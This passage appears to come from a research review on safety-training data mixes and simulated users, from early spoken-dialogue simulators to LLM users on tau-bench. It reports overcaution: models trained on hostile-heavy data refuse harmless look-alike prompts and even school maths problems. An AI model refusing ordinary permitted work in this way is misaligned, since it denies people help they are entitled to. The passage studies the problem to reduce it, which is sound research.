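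A model can also give a general answer instead of either complying fully or refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that a strict line between complying and refusing works poorly in biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer can be safe even if a detailed one isn't. A general answer does less harm than a detailed one if the user is hostile, and helps more than a refusal if the user isn't, so guessing the user's intent correctly matters less.

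### Does hostile-heavy training raise refusals?

Mostly yes, though the size of the effect depends on the training method and on what the harmless examples look like.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained a small model on 2,000 prompts and set the hostile share at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. They rewarded safe replies to the hostile prompts and helpful replies to the others. With reinforcement learning, a higher hostile share made the model safer against attacks but also more likely to refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When they trained on hostile prompts alone, the model resorted to refusing. The hostile share made little difference with supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which learn from fixed example replies.

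In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) did find a large effect with supervised fine-tuning. They started from a Llama 3 model with its safety training removed and weighted hostile examples by α in the loss and harmless ones by 1 − α. Every hostile example had a refusal as its target reply. To test the result, they had another model rewrite the hostile training requests as harmless ones, keeping as much of the wording as possible. For instance, a request about stealing documents from an office filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally.

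The model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions before training, 71% after training with α = 0.2 and 100% with α = 1. After training, it also refused 45% and 96%, respectively, of looser paraphrases that dropped some of the original details. One likely reason these results disagree with those of Kim and colleagues is that Kim and colleagues' supervised examples were reasoning traces and answers copied from a larger model, which were less uniform than plain refusals.

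The choice of harmless data mattered a great deal. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions with just 248 harmless requests made from the hostile ones:

| | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses ordinary chat requests | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Refuses school maths problems | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Refuses hard look-alike prompts | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
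| Complies with harmful requests | 86% | 1.4% | 8% |

A model that refuses 96% of school maths problems has learned more than a wrong base rate. If a phrase appears only in the hostile half of a dataset, its likelihood ratio there is infinite, and correcting for the hostile share cannot lower it. The dataset therefore needs to cover harmless people who use the same phrase, as well as hostile ones. Even with the matched examples, refusals stayed well above their starting level and more harmful requests got through. The tests also identified refusals by keywords, which is a crude method.

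The replies can also teach a model to react to surface cues. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the replies in safety data into stock refusals and reasons for refusing. Training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a similar level.

Harmless data also helps more when the model learns from it at the same time as safety data. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, found that preference training on safety alone raised a model's harmless replies from 47% to 90%, but cut its helpfulness win rate from 50% to 36%. With a stronger way of choosing the training pairs, teaching safety and helpfulness one after the other gave a win rate of 40%, while teaching both at once gave 54%. Both versions gave harmless replies more than 99% of the time.

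Adding more hostile prompts doesn't always make models safer, either. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety data into the fine-tuning of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The mixes that produced safer models generally also produced more refusals of harmless prompts. But with one noisy dataset, in which some harmful requests had compliant replies, a larger share of safety data made the models less safe.

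### Training on intent itself

If refusals go wrong because models react to wording, teaching models to recognise what the user wants might help. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, built a dataset called AIMS to try this. They chose ambiguous prompts, which an ensemble of classifiers estimated had a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. For each prompt, annotators wrote a sentence describing what the user wanted and judged whether it was harmful. The dataset contains 1,724 intent labels for 1,275 prompts.

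The annotators often disagreed about whether prompts were harmful or safe. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and their labels matched the source dataset's for only 72% of prompts. So even the "true" hostile share of such data depends on who labels it.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train safety classifiers that state the user's intent before giving a verdict. One version was rewarded for a correct verdict in the right format, while the other also had to state an intent that matched the human description. Across five outside benchmarks, the average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, was 0.818 for the first version and 0.836 for the second. The gain is small but probably real, since each score falls outside the other's 95% interval. On individual benchmarks,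 the score rose from 0.904 to 0.958 on one made up of harmless prompts that sound dangerous and their harmful counterparts, but fell from 0.833 to 0.808 on another.

In several cases, a classifier with ordinary supervised training correctly described a prompt's harmless aim but still classified the prompt as harmful, apparently because of its keywords.

In *IntentionReasoner*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) report far larger gains from training on 163,000 queries with machine-written intent analysis. Their classifiers wrongly refused 0% to 1.8% of harmless prompts, while several earlier classifiers wrongly refused 18% to 20%. But they counted only outright refusals as errors for their own system, and some of their training data came from the same sources as the tests.

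None of these scores carries over to real traffic, because F1 depends on the base rate. A classifier that catches 90% of hostile prompts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.90 when half the prompts are hostile. When only 0.1% are hostile, fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is correct, and its F1 falls to about 0.02. AIMS shows that labelled intents can improve the classification of hard prompts, but its prompts are deliberately unrepresentative, and the experiments tested classifiers, not assistants.

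### Users who adapt to the model

The real hostile share, r, treated so far as a fixed number, can change with the assistant. Someone who wants help with a crime may reword a refused request, tell others what worked or leave for another product, whereas someone in distress doesn't usually choose words to defeat an assistant's training. Because what hostile users send depends on the assistant, the user distribution becomes p(u | θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters.

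Hostile users undermine frequency matching. Logs from last year's model record what hostile users sent to that model. If a developer trains a new model on data that matches those frequencies, hostile users will switch to whatever it handles badly, and the logs will be out of date.

Adaptation also weakens the evidence in each message. As hostile users learn to write like harmless ones, the likelihood ratio falls from 20 towards 1, and the chance of hostility falls from 2% towards the base rate of 0.1%. At a ratio of 1, the wording gives no evidence of intent, and the assistant can only weigh what its answer would make possible.

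Suppose hostile requests come in two forms, A and B, and a developer can choose between two models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on form A | 1% | 5% |
| Fails on form B | 20% | 5% |
| Failure rate if 95% of hostile users send A | 1.95% | 5% |
| Failure rate if they all switch to B | 20% | 5% |

Model 1 is better as long as hostile users keep behaving as they did in the logs, but under Model 2 they gain nothing by changing their behaviour.

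### Expected loss and worst-case loss

Ordinary training would choose Model 1, because it minimises the expected loss under one distribution:

minimise over θ: E_p[loss(θ, u)].

Distributionally robust optimisation would choose Model 2. The developer specifies a set Q of distributions that might occur and minimises the loss under the worst of them:

minimise over θ: max over q in Q of E_q[loss(θ, u)].

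If Q contains every possible mix of some listed groups, the worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), kinds of harm that were rare in training made up 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. Without the paper's training method, models gave harmful replies to 29.7% of test prompts about these harms and 16.5% of the others. At those rates, the average is 18.3% with the training mix, 21.6% with the test mix and 29.7% in the worst case, where every prompt is about a rare harm. The method, which presents the training examples in a planned order, cut the rate for rare harms to 7.5% without raising the rate for the others, which fell to 4.4%.

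Minimising expected loss gives rare groups little weight, and the result is only as good as the frequencies used. Worst-case training avoids relying on one set of frequencies, but its result depends on which distributions Q contains. For instance, a developer might let q make any conversation at most ten times likelier than in the logs. The worst case is then the average loss over the tenth of conversations with the highest loss. Hostile users who make up 0.1% of the logs could make up at most 1% under any such q, and a form of request that never appears in the logs would still have probability zero.

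If Q is too broad, harmless users get more needless refusals. Planning for a hostile share of 1% instead of 0.1% raises the chance of hostility in the original example from 2% to 17%, so refusing becomes worthwhile once H is about five times R instead of 50 times. If Q allows a hostile share of 100% and harm is worse than a needless refusal, the safest policy is to refuse anything a hostile user might send, including the question about fireworks.

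Worst-case training is also sensitive to bad labels. An example with the wrong target reply tends to keep a high loss, so the objective gives it more weight, which is a serious problem with data as noisy as the worst set in *DataRx*. The optimisation can also be unstable, because the model is trained to lower the loss while q is chosen to raise it. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, note that training with opposed objectives can oscillate, as it does in two-player games. They averaged the weights of four separate runs to get a steadier model, which takes four times as much training compute.

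A developer can use different objectives for different users. Confused and distressed users don't change their behaviour to exploit a model's weaknesses, so the measured frequency of their behaviour remains useful, and the developer can give more weight to cases where a mistake would be more severe. For hostile users, it makes more sense to cover many forms of request and train against the worst, while including enough harmless requests that look similar to limit needless refusals. A simulator of hostile users would have to change its approach when the assistant refuses, which a fixed set of old hostile messages can't do.

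## Experiments with spoken dialogue systems, 1997 to 2013

By the late 1990s, engineers were training dialogue systems on simulated users who react to each reply. The systems booked flights or taught physics by voice, and the simulators consisted of probability tables and hand-written rules. These setups were simple enough that researchers could list every state a conversation might reach and count how many of those states their data contained. None of the simulated users was hostile or suicidal, so the closest equivalents to the rare behaviour that matters for safety are callers who get confused, ask for something the system can't handle or hang up.

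The dialogue manager, which chooses the system's next move, was the part that learned. In a flight-booking system, it decides whether to ask for the city and the date together or separately, and whether to confirm the user's answers. A full set of such choices is called a policy. Reinforcement learning can find a good policy by trial and error, but it needs many conversations. According to *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques for Reinforcement-Learning of Dialogue Management* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006), even trivial problems had more than 100,000 combinations of states and actions, while a typical collection held about a thousand annotated dialogues. Researchers therefore fitted a user model to the recorded dialogues and trained the policy in simulated conversations with it.

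### From pairs of actions to agendas

Most of these simulators produced intentions instead of words. For "I want to go to London", a simulator would produce a speech act (provide information), a slot (destination city) and a value (London).

In 1997, Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the bigram model, which estimates

P(user action | previous system action)

by counting pairs in the recordings. If callers gave a destination in 70 of the 100 cases where the system asked for one, the simulated caller does so 70% of the time. The model ignores everything before the last system action, so a simulated caller can say he is flying from New York and, one question later, that he is going to New York.

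The same three researchers then restricted the model to replies that a designer considers sensible and set the probability of all others to zero. Later papers call this version the Levin model. After a request for a slot, it needs only the probability that the caller fills that slot and the probabilities that the caller volunteers others. The conversations become more orderly, but the simulator cannot produce a reply that no designer anticipated.

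Neither model gives the caller a stable goal. Scheffler and Young added one, represented as a table of slots and values, and mapped every path through a conversation as a network. At some points in the network the goal determines the next step, and at others the simulator draws it at random, with probabilities estimated from data. In a cinema-booking example, the caller can mumble something incomprehensible because a designer included a branch for it, and a random draw decides whether this happens. If it doesn't, the goal decides whether the caller asks for a list of films or for showtimes.

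Pietquin combined the two approaches by making Levin's probabilities depend on the caller's goal and memory:

P(provide slot | request slot, goal, memory).

A counter records how many times the caller has given each piece of information, and the chance that the caller hangs up can depend on that count. Pietquin chose all the probabilities by hand.

In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007) gave the simulated user a goal and an agenda, which is a stack of things the user still has to say. Someone looking for a cheap restaurant might start with "say it's a restaurant", "say cheap", "ask for the phone number" and "say goodbye". On each turn, the simulator takes one or more items off the top. If the system mishears "cheap", the simulator puts a correction on top of the stack, so the user can deal with the misunderstanding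 and then carry on.

This simulator needed no training data. A policy trained on it completed more than 90% of tasks with human subjects. This is some of the best evidence from the period that simulated users can produce a system that works for people. But the tasks were ordinary, and the completion rate doesn't show whether the failures were concentrated among confused callers. Later work fitted the simulator to real behaviour. *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda* treats the goal and agenda as a hidden state of mind and trains the model on real dialogues. *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation* (Keizer, Gasic and colleagues, 2010) uses real data to set the probabilities of the simulator's random choices between reactions.

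### Telling simulated callers from real ones

Schatzmann, Georgila and Young (2005), in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, fitted the bigram, Levin and Pietquin models to real travel-booking dialogues. They had 697 dialogues with four booking systems and kept a tenth of them for testing.

They first gave each simulator the start of a real conversation and compared its next turn with the caller's. Precision is the share of the simulator's actions that the caller also made, and recall is the share of the caller's actions that the simulator produced. The bigram model had a precision of 18% and a recall of 22%, Levin's had 38% and 32%, and Pietquin's had 40% and 33%. Even the best model missed about two thirds of the callers' actions, though a reply can be plausible without matching the recorded one.

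Next, they generated 150 whole dialogues with each simulator and compared them with the real ones. They had no access to the four original booking systems, so they wrote a new one that behaved like an average of them. To allow for this, they treated the range of results across the four real systems as the target. Some of the remaining differences could come from the new system rather than the simulators.

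The better models got several averages right. The mean length of dialogues with Pietquin's model was within two turns of the real figure. But the lengths varied too little with all three simulators, and the system could interpret too many of the simulated users' actions. Simulated callers also reached their goals more often than real callers, although they took longer, perhaps because real callers hang up when progress is slow. Simple statistics like these were enough to tell the simulated dialogues from the real ones.

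Much of the behaviour missing from the simulated data came from callers who didn't know what the system could do. Many real callers asked for things like a window seat or car insurance, which the system usually failed to understand. Simulated users made such requests much less often. Schatzmann and colleagues suggest that the real callers included many novices, whose calls were long and full of errors, and a few experts, who finished quickly. The simulators didn't distinguish between the two groups. Novices were common, so simulators can miss common behaviour as well as rare behaviour.

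The 2006 survey by Schatzmann and colleagues points to a likely cause. These models predict what a user will do from what other users did in the same situation, so they tend to produce an average user unless someone models separate groups of users.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 10% of callers are lost and give an unusable answer 80% of the time, while the rest do so 5% of the time. The overall rate is 12.5%, which a simulator can match by giving every answer a 12.5% chance of being unusable. But in a call with ten answers, about 9.7% of real callers would give six or more unusable ones, compared with 0.05% of simulated callers. A system trained on this simulator would learn to repeat a question but would get very little practice with callers who stay lost.

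### Training on one simulator, testing on another

Researchers usually tested a policy on the simulator that had trained it. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) checked whether the results held up on a different simulator. They fitted three user models to the same 697 dialogues, trained a policy on each model and tested every policy on all three models, a method called cross-model evaluation.

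The task was to book a one-way flight by filling four slots: the two cities, the date and the time. Each slot could be unknown, known or confirmed, giving 3⁴ = 81 states, and the system had 256 possible actions. Each policy trained for 100,000 rounds. In testing, a policy earned 25 points for every slot it filled and 25 more for confirming it, and lost one point per action, so a perfect score was just under 200.

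The bigram policy scored 129.9 on its own simulator, 20% better than the best hand-written system (108.2), but only 62.9 on Pietquin's model. The score of 62.9 is imprecise, with a standard error of 14.3 over 100 dialogues, but the drop is far too large to be chance. Policies trained on the Levin and Pietquin models still did well on the bigram model, where all three policies scored about the same. Testing on the bigram model alone would therefore not have revealed that one of the policies was much worse than the others.

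The bigram policy failed because of how it had learned to use implicit confirmations, in which the system repeats what it heard, for instance by asking, "And on what date do you want to go to New York?" The recordings contained many replies to such turns. The bigram model couldn't learn that callers may not answer a confirmation with no question attached, so its simulated callers kept replying, and the policy learned to confirm slots without asking anything. Pietquin's callers often stayed silent after these confirmations, especially if the system had heard correctly, and the policy repeatedly wasted turns waiting for them.

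Cross-model evaluation exposes a fault only if the simulators differ on the relevant behaviour. All three policies opened by asking for all four pieces of information at once. On average they requested more than 90% of the missing information in each state, while the real systems requested between 24% and 43%. Real callers would probably misunderstand so many questions at once or hang up, but none of the simulators reproduced either reaction. In an example from the 2006 survey, the system asks six questions in one turn and the simulated caller answers all six. Cross-simulator tests of language-model assistants have the same weakness when the simulators come from similar models.

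Schatzmann and colleagues also tried to check the policies against real people without running a new trial. For 643 of the real dialogues, they measured how closely the system's actions matched those a learned policy would have chosen, and whether dialogues with a closer match had higher scores. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for the Levin policy and 0.16 for the bigram policy. They call the last figure statistically insignificant, though by the usual test a correlation of 0.16 across 643 dialogues would be significant. The order agrees with the cross-model results, but even a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores. The check is also weakest for the policies' most unusual behaviour, asking for everything at once, because the real systems rarely did this.

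### Why a less realistic student trained a better tutor

In *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning*, Ai, Tetreault and Litman (2007) found a case where a deliberately unrealistic simulator did better than more realistic ones, although the cross-model results seem to favour the most realistic simulator available. They had 130 dialogues between 26 students and a spoken physics tutor. After each answer, the policy chose either strong feedback, such as "This is great!", or weak feedback, such as "well". The aim was to make students sound certain in as many answers as possible.

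Each simulated student replied with answers recorded from real ones. Every answer was either correct or incorrect and either certain or uncertain, which gives four types. The three simulators differed in how they chose:

- The realistic simulator picked a type as often as real students had after the same question and feedback.
- The restricted random simulator also took account of the question and feedback, but gave each of the four types a probability of 25%.
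- The fully random simulator picked any recorded answer, whatever the question.

Each simulator produced 40,000 dialogues, and Ai and colleagues trained a policy on each set. They tested each policy in 500 dialogues with the realistic simulator as the student. A dialogue counted as a success if the share of the student's answers that were certain was above the median under the old tutor, so the old tutor would succeed in 250 of 500.

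| Simulator used for training | Successes out of 500 | Frequent test states that were also frequent in training |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 222 | 70.1% |
| Restricted random | 390 | 76.3% |
| Fully random | 192 | 65.2% |

Ai and colleagues attribute the result to gaps in the real data. In the simplest version of the task, a state consists of whether the latest answer was correct and what percentage had been wrong so far. In the 130 dialogues, 25.8% of the possible states never occurred. The realistic simulator could reach these states through a fallback rule but seldom did, so the policy trained with it had little chance to learn what to do in them. The restricted random simulator reached them more often because it chose every type of answer with equal probability.

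The fully random student made too many mistakes. Most recorded answers are wrong for any given question, so it was wrong 90% of the time and kept ending up deep in the tutor's correction routines, where the students in the test seldom went. Real students were right about 60% of the time and restricted random students 50%, so the restricted random students still had ordinary lessons.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A new policy can change which states students reach, so states that were rare in training may become frequent in the test, even though the realistic simulator was used for both. The table suggests that this happened, since 30% of the frequent test states had not been frequent in the realistic simulator's training data. But the six-point difference between 70.1% and 76.3% seems small next to the difference between 222 and 390 successes.

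The size of the advantage also depends on the measure. Ai and colleagues tried four versions of the task, combining two ways of describing the state with two ways of rewarding the policy. The restricted random simulator had the most successes in all four, between 301 and 390. But on the average share of certain answers, it was significantly better in only one version, by 46% to 36%.

Ai (2009), in *User Simulation for Spoken Dialog System Development*, repeated the comparison but tested the policies on a more human-like simulated student, whose answers also depended on earlier performance on similar questions. The policy trained on the restricted random simulator now had 413 successes, compared with 227 for one trained on a realistic simulator like the earlier one and 183 for one trained on the fully random simulator. A policy trained on the test student itself had 240.

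Ai also considered whether the restricted random simulator had done better only because it resembled weak students. Earlier work by Lemon and Liu had found that policies trained on novices work acceptably for experts, but policies trained on experts do badly with novices. To test this, Ai lowered the realistic simulator's rate of correct answers to 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%. The resulting policies had 215, 233, 210 and 202 successes, so weaker students didn't explain the restricted random simulator's advantage.

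Policies trained directly on the real dialogues did even worse. The one trained on a collection of 100 dialogues had 137 successes, the one trained on a collection of 130 had 182, and the one trained on both collections had 152.

No human student used any of these policies, which is the main limit on the evidence. The more human-like simulated student was fitted to the same small collection of dialogues, so it could share the other simulators' mistakes. Ai warns that restricted random simulation may not be best for every task, since its advantage probably depended on how sparse the data was.

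The experiments support prioritising coverage over frequency matching in training, provided the simulated behaviour still makes sense in context. They provide much less evidence about rare behaviour, because the "frequent" states in the table each made up at least 1% of a dataset and success was averaged over all students. The fully random simulator explored some rare states at the ends of the correction routines, but this hardly affected its score because test students seldom reached them. A rare state with serious consequences would have had just as little effect on the score.

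### What the metrics reward

To choose a simulator without training a policy on each candidate, a developer needs a way to score the simulators themselves. In *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations*, Pietquin and Hastie (2012) list eight requirements for a good metric, and none of the metrics they reviewed meets all eight. A good metric should check that simulated actions have the same statistics as real ones and that they form consistent sequences. It should assess the policies that the simulator trains, predict how a system will perform with real users, and measure whether the simulator can generalise to dialogues missing from the data. It should also give a single number for ranking, work for any task and system, and need no human judges.

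Generalisation matters most for rare behaviour, because a simulator needs it to produce actions that the recordings don't contain. Precision and recall penalise them by counting any action the real caller didn't take as an error, even if another caller might well have taken it.

Expected accuracy, the chance that a simulator's action matches the real user's, can reward a simulator for leaving out less common behaviour. In *User Simulation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Georgila, Henderson and Lemon (2006) give an example in which 90% of callers name their departure city and 10% ask for help. A simulator with the same proportions scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, while one that always names a city and never asks for help scores 90%.

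Pietquin and Hastie say that Kullback–Leibler divergence, which studies of language-model users still rely on, also penalises simulated behaviour that is missing from the real data, but the size of the penalty depends on the direction of the comparison. Weighting the terms by real frequencies gives a simulator that spends 5% of its turns on unseen behaviour a penalty of only about 0.05 nats, because it has slightly less probability left for everything else. Weighting them by simulated frequencies makes the penalty infinite, so the symmetric version, which averages the two directions, is also infinite.

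Perplexity measures how well a simulator predicts N real examples that it wasn't fitted to:

PP = 2^(−(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(x_i)),

where p(x_i) is the probability it gives to example i. Lower is better, and unseen behaviour costs a simulator only the probability it takes away from real behaviour. Georgila and colleagues note that perplexity is hit hard when a simulator gives a very low probability to something a real user did. Pietquin and Hastie's text says that perplexity can measure generalisation, while their summary table says it can't. It does test predictions on new data from the same source, but the 2006 survey points out that this doesn't guarantee sensible replies once a new policy takes the conversation somewhere unfamiliar.

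The speech researcher Jason Williams proposed in 2008 to compare results instead of actions. Each dialogue gets a score for how well the system did, and the normalised Cramér–von Mises divergence measures the gap between the real and simulated distributions of scores:

D = √(12N/(4N² − 1)) × √(Σ (F₀(x_i) − F₁(x_i))²).

Here x_i are the N real scores, and F₀(x) and F₁(x) are the shares of real and simulated dialogues that score below x, with ties counting half. D ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. Unseen behaviour does not raise D if it leads to similar scores, but a simulator can also get a low D with unrealistic conversations.

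Rieser and Lemon's SUPER score compares how often real and simulated users take each possible action in each context. It adds a point if the two frequencies are close, and subtracts a point if the gap is proportionally too large or if only one group takes the action. The total is averaged over actions and contexts.

To see how rare behaviour affects these metrics, suppose that at some point in a conversation 99.9% of real users reply normally and 0.1% express distress, while nobody in the logs makes a threat. A faithful simulator reproduces these proportions. A narrow one produces only normal replies. An exploratory one produces 90% normal replies, 5% distress and 5% threats.

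| Metric | Better | Faithful | Narrow | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | higher | 99.8% | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| KL divergence, weighted by real frequencies | lower | 0 | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| Perplexity | lower | 1.008 | 1.014 | 1.11 |
| Cramér–von Mises divergence | lower | 0 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| SUPER | higher | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The Cramér–von Mises figures are based on the assumption that the system does worst with distressed and threatening users. In the SUPER figures, frequencies within 10 percentage points count as close. For KL divergence and perplexity, the narrow simulator's chance of producing distress is set to one in a million, because zero would make both infinite.

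SUPER is the only metric that penalises a missing rare behaviour as heavily as a missing common one, but a simulator that expressed distress once in a million replies would avoid the penalty. Of the three simulators, only the exploratory one would give a developer many distressed users to train on, yet SUPER rates it no higher than the narrow one, and the other four metrics rate it far lower.

Ai's results suggest judging a simulator by the policy trained with it instead. Pietquin and Hastie include this among their metrics, but it requires testing the policy on real users, which people build simulators largely to avoid.

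## Direct comparisons of language-model users with real people

Researchers have begun to compare language-model users with people in the same situations, much as Schatzmann and colleagues did with callers and simulators based on probability tables. In most of these studies, researchers give the simulator a task that a person had, so both groups have the same intents in the same proportions. The remaining differences are in how users with a given intent behave, and reweighting intents can't correct those.

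### The same tasks with 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used τ-bench, a benchmark with 165 airline and retail tasks. In each task, a customer makes a request, such as booking a flight or returning an air purifier, and the assistant must look up and change records without breaking company policy. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the right state. The researchers varied only the customer, keeping the tasks and the assistant (GPT-5.2) the same. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers, with three conversations per task, and had 31 language models play the customers in the same tasks.

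They summarised the results in an index from 0 to 100, which is the average of six scores. Four compare behaviour: communication style, how much information users give, how they clarify things and how they react to errors. The other two compare the assistant's success rates and the ratings that users gave it. The behaviour scores come from counting features such as polite phrases. If a feature appears at rate H among people and M among simulated users, its score is

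100 × 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H),

which is 100 when the rates are equal and 0 when only one group shows the feature.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Some of the gaps in individual features were much larger, as these figures for GPT-4o show:

| Share of user messages that | People | GPT-4o as user |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
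| contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change approach or ask for an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulators seldom reproduced people's terse replies, their habit of withholding details until asked, or their anger. In one example, a person answered a request for identification with just a name and a postcode. That person's return took eight turns, compared with three when GPT-4o played the customer. People wrote things like "This is ridiculous" where simulated customers tended to apologise or suggest an alternative.

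The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. A developer who relied on that simulator would report about 40% fewer failures than occurred with people. The program's measure of success is crude, though, since people judged the assistant successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures.

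Asking for more difficult behaviour didn't fix the problem. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%, but uncertain ones rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. Emotional messages became rarer, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The test used one prompt and one model, so it shows only that a sensible-looking instruction can backfire.

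The human conversations were probably tidier than real customer service conversations. Participants were playing a part, and people rarely get as angry about someone else's purchase as about their own. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to check whether the participant in each conversation had followed the instructions with reasonable effort and avoided making up facts, and kept only the conversations that passed. When they tested this filter on 51 conversations, it rejected 15, including 6 that a human reviewer would have kept. A confused customer who misremembers an order number could easily fail such a check, so the study may understate how much confusion the simulators leave out.

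### Differences by difficulty and group

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited a human comparison group from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They gave each person four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the assistant. To choose the 18 tasks, they had GPT-4o play both customer and assistant five times per task, then picked three tasks at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%).

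The assistant's average success rate was 45.2% with Americans and 50% with simulated customers. These averages were close because errors at different levels of difficulty partly cancelled out. On tasks where the assistant had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Ignoring the direction of the errors, the average gap across the six levels was 15.1 percentage points, which Seshadri and colleagues call the calibration error.

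Part of this pattern is probably due to chance. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵), so some tasks in the 0% group likely had a true success rate above 0%. Repeating the test with the same simulator would also have given a figure above 0% for that group. With only three tasks at each level, chance may also explain some of the drop from 60% to 39%.

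The differences between groups of Americans are harder to explain away. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 participants. A clear difference remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But the study recruited only these two combinations of race and dialect, so its results can't show which aspect of the conversations caused the difference.

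The results by country are weaker. Among people aged 18 to 34, success ranged from 43.5% in Kenya to 46.2% in India, and the differences between countries weren't statistically significant. The calibration errors of 15.6 to 18.9 points are also somewhat inflated. The measure counts every deviation as positive, so with about 40 people in a group, chance alone would produce an error of 4 or 5 points even if the simulator were perfect.

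The most useful evidence on confused users comes from Seshadri and colleagues, who assigned blame for 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The user alone was responsible for 62% of the failures with people but 40% of those with simulated customers. The assistant alone was responsible for 24% and 49%, respectively. They attribute the difference to the ambiguity, misunderstandings and partial compliance that people bring to a conversation. The samples are small, but they suggest that an assistant trained with these simulators would get too little practice at noticing when a customer has misunderstood.

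The assistant's success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the simulator between evaluations could therefore hide a real improvement in the assistant or make it seem to improve when it hadn't.

### Simulators trained on real users' messages

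Models trained to be helpful might be polite and explicit when simulating users because their training rewarded those traits. To avoid this, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, started from a version of Llama 3 with no assistant training and trained it on the users' side of 343,951 WildChat conversations. The resulting model, UserLM-8b, learned to write each user message from a short summary of the user's intent and the conversation so far, and to produce an end marker where the real user had stopped.

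Researchers compared UserLM-8b with ordinary assistants told to act as users. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in its role as the user 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question. UserLM-8b stayed in role 94% of the time. On average, a detector of AI-written text rated real users' messages 90% likely to be human-written, UserLM-8b's 80% and GPT-4o's 3%.

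Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants are worse at simulating users. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker assistant than GPT-4o, stayed in role 80% of the time and was less easily talked out of its original request. But GPT-4o did better on three of the six measures, including the variety of its opening messages, so the comparison shows only that a stronger assistant can be a worse simulator. They also found that user models worked less well when trained from an assistant than from a model without assistant training.

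Naous and colleagues tested how this affected results by having simulated users bring 65 maths and programming problems to GPT-4o. It solved 74.6% of them when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They regard the lower figure as more realistic, but no people attempted the same tasks, so there is no human success rate to check it against.

UserLM-8b may have lowered the assistant's score by being a less competent user. It revealed 77% of the information in the original task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and was far more likely to add demands of its own, such as a rule against using certain built-in functions. Real users also leave things out and add demands, but so would a model that had lost track of its task. When Zhou and colleagues later tested UserLM-8b and three other specialised simulators on τ-bench, the assistant succeeded less often with the simulators than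 with people, and UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The researchers attribute the lower success rate to the simulators' limited ability to follow complex instructions.

### Reacting to an unfamiliar assistant

A simulator trained on logs learns how users react to only one kind of assistant. If developers use it to train a new assistant, they need it to react plausibly to behaviour that isn't in the logs. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conversations between people and two shopping assistants, one helpful and one deliberately bad. The bad one misread keywords, went off on tangents and used a degraded search engine. The dataset has over 4,000 conversations, and participants didn't know which assistant they had, according to the Google post *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026). Afterwards, they reported how satisfied or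 frustrated they had felt at each turn.

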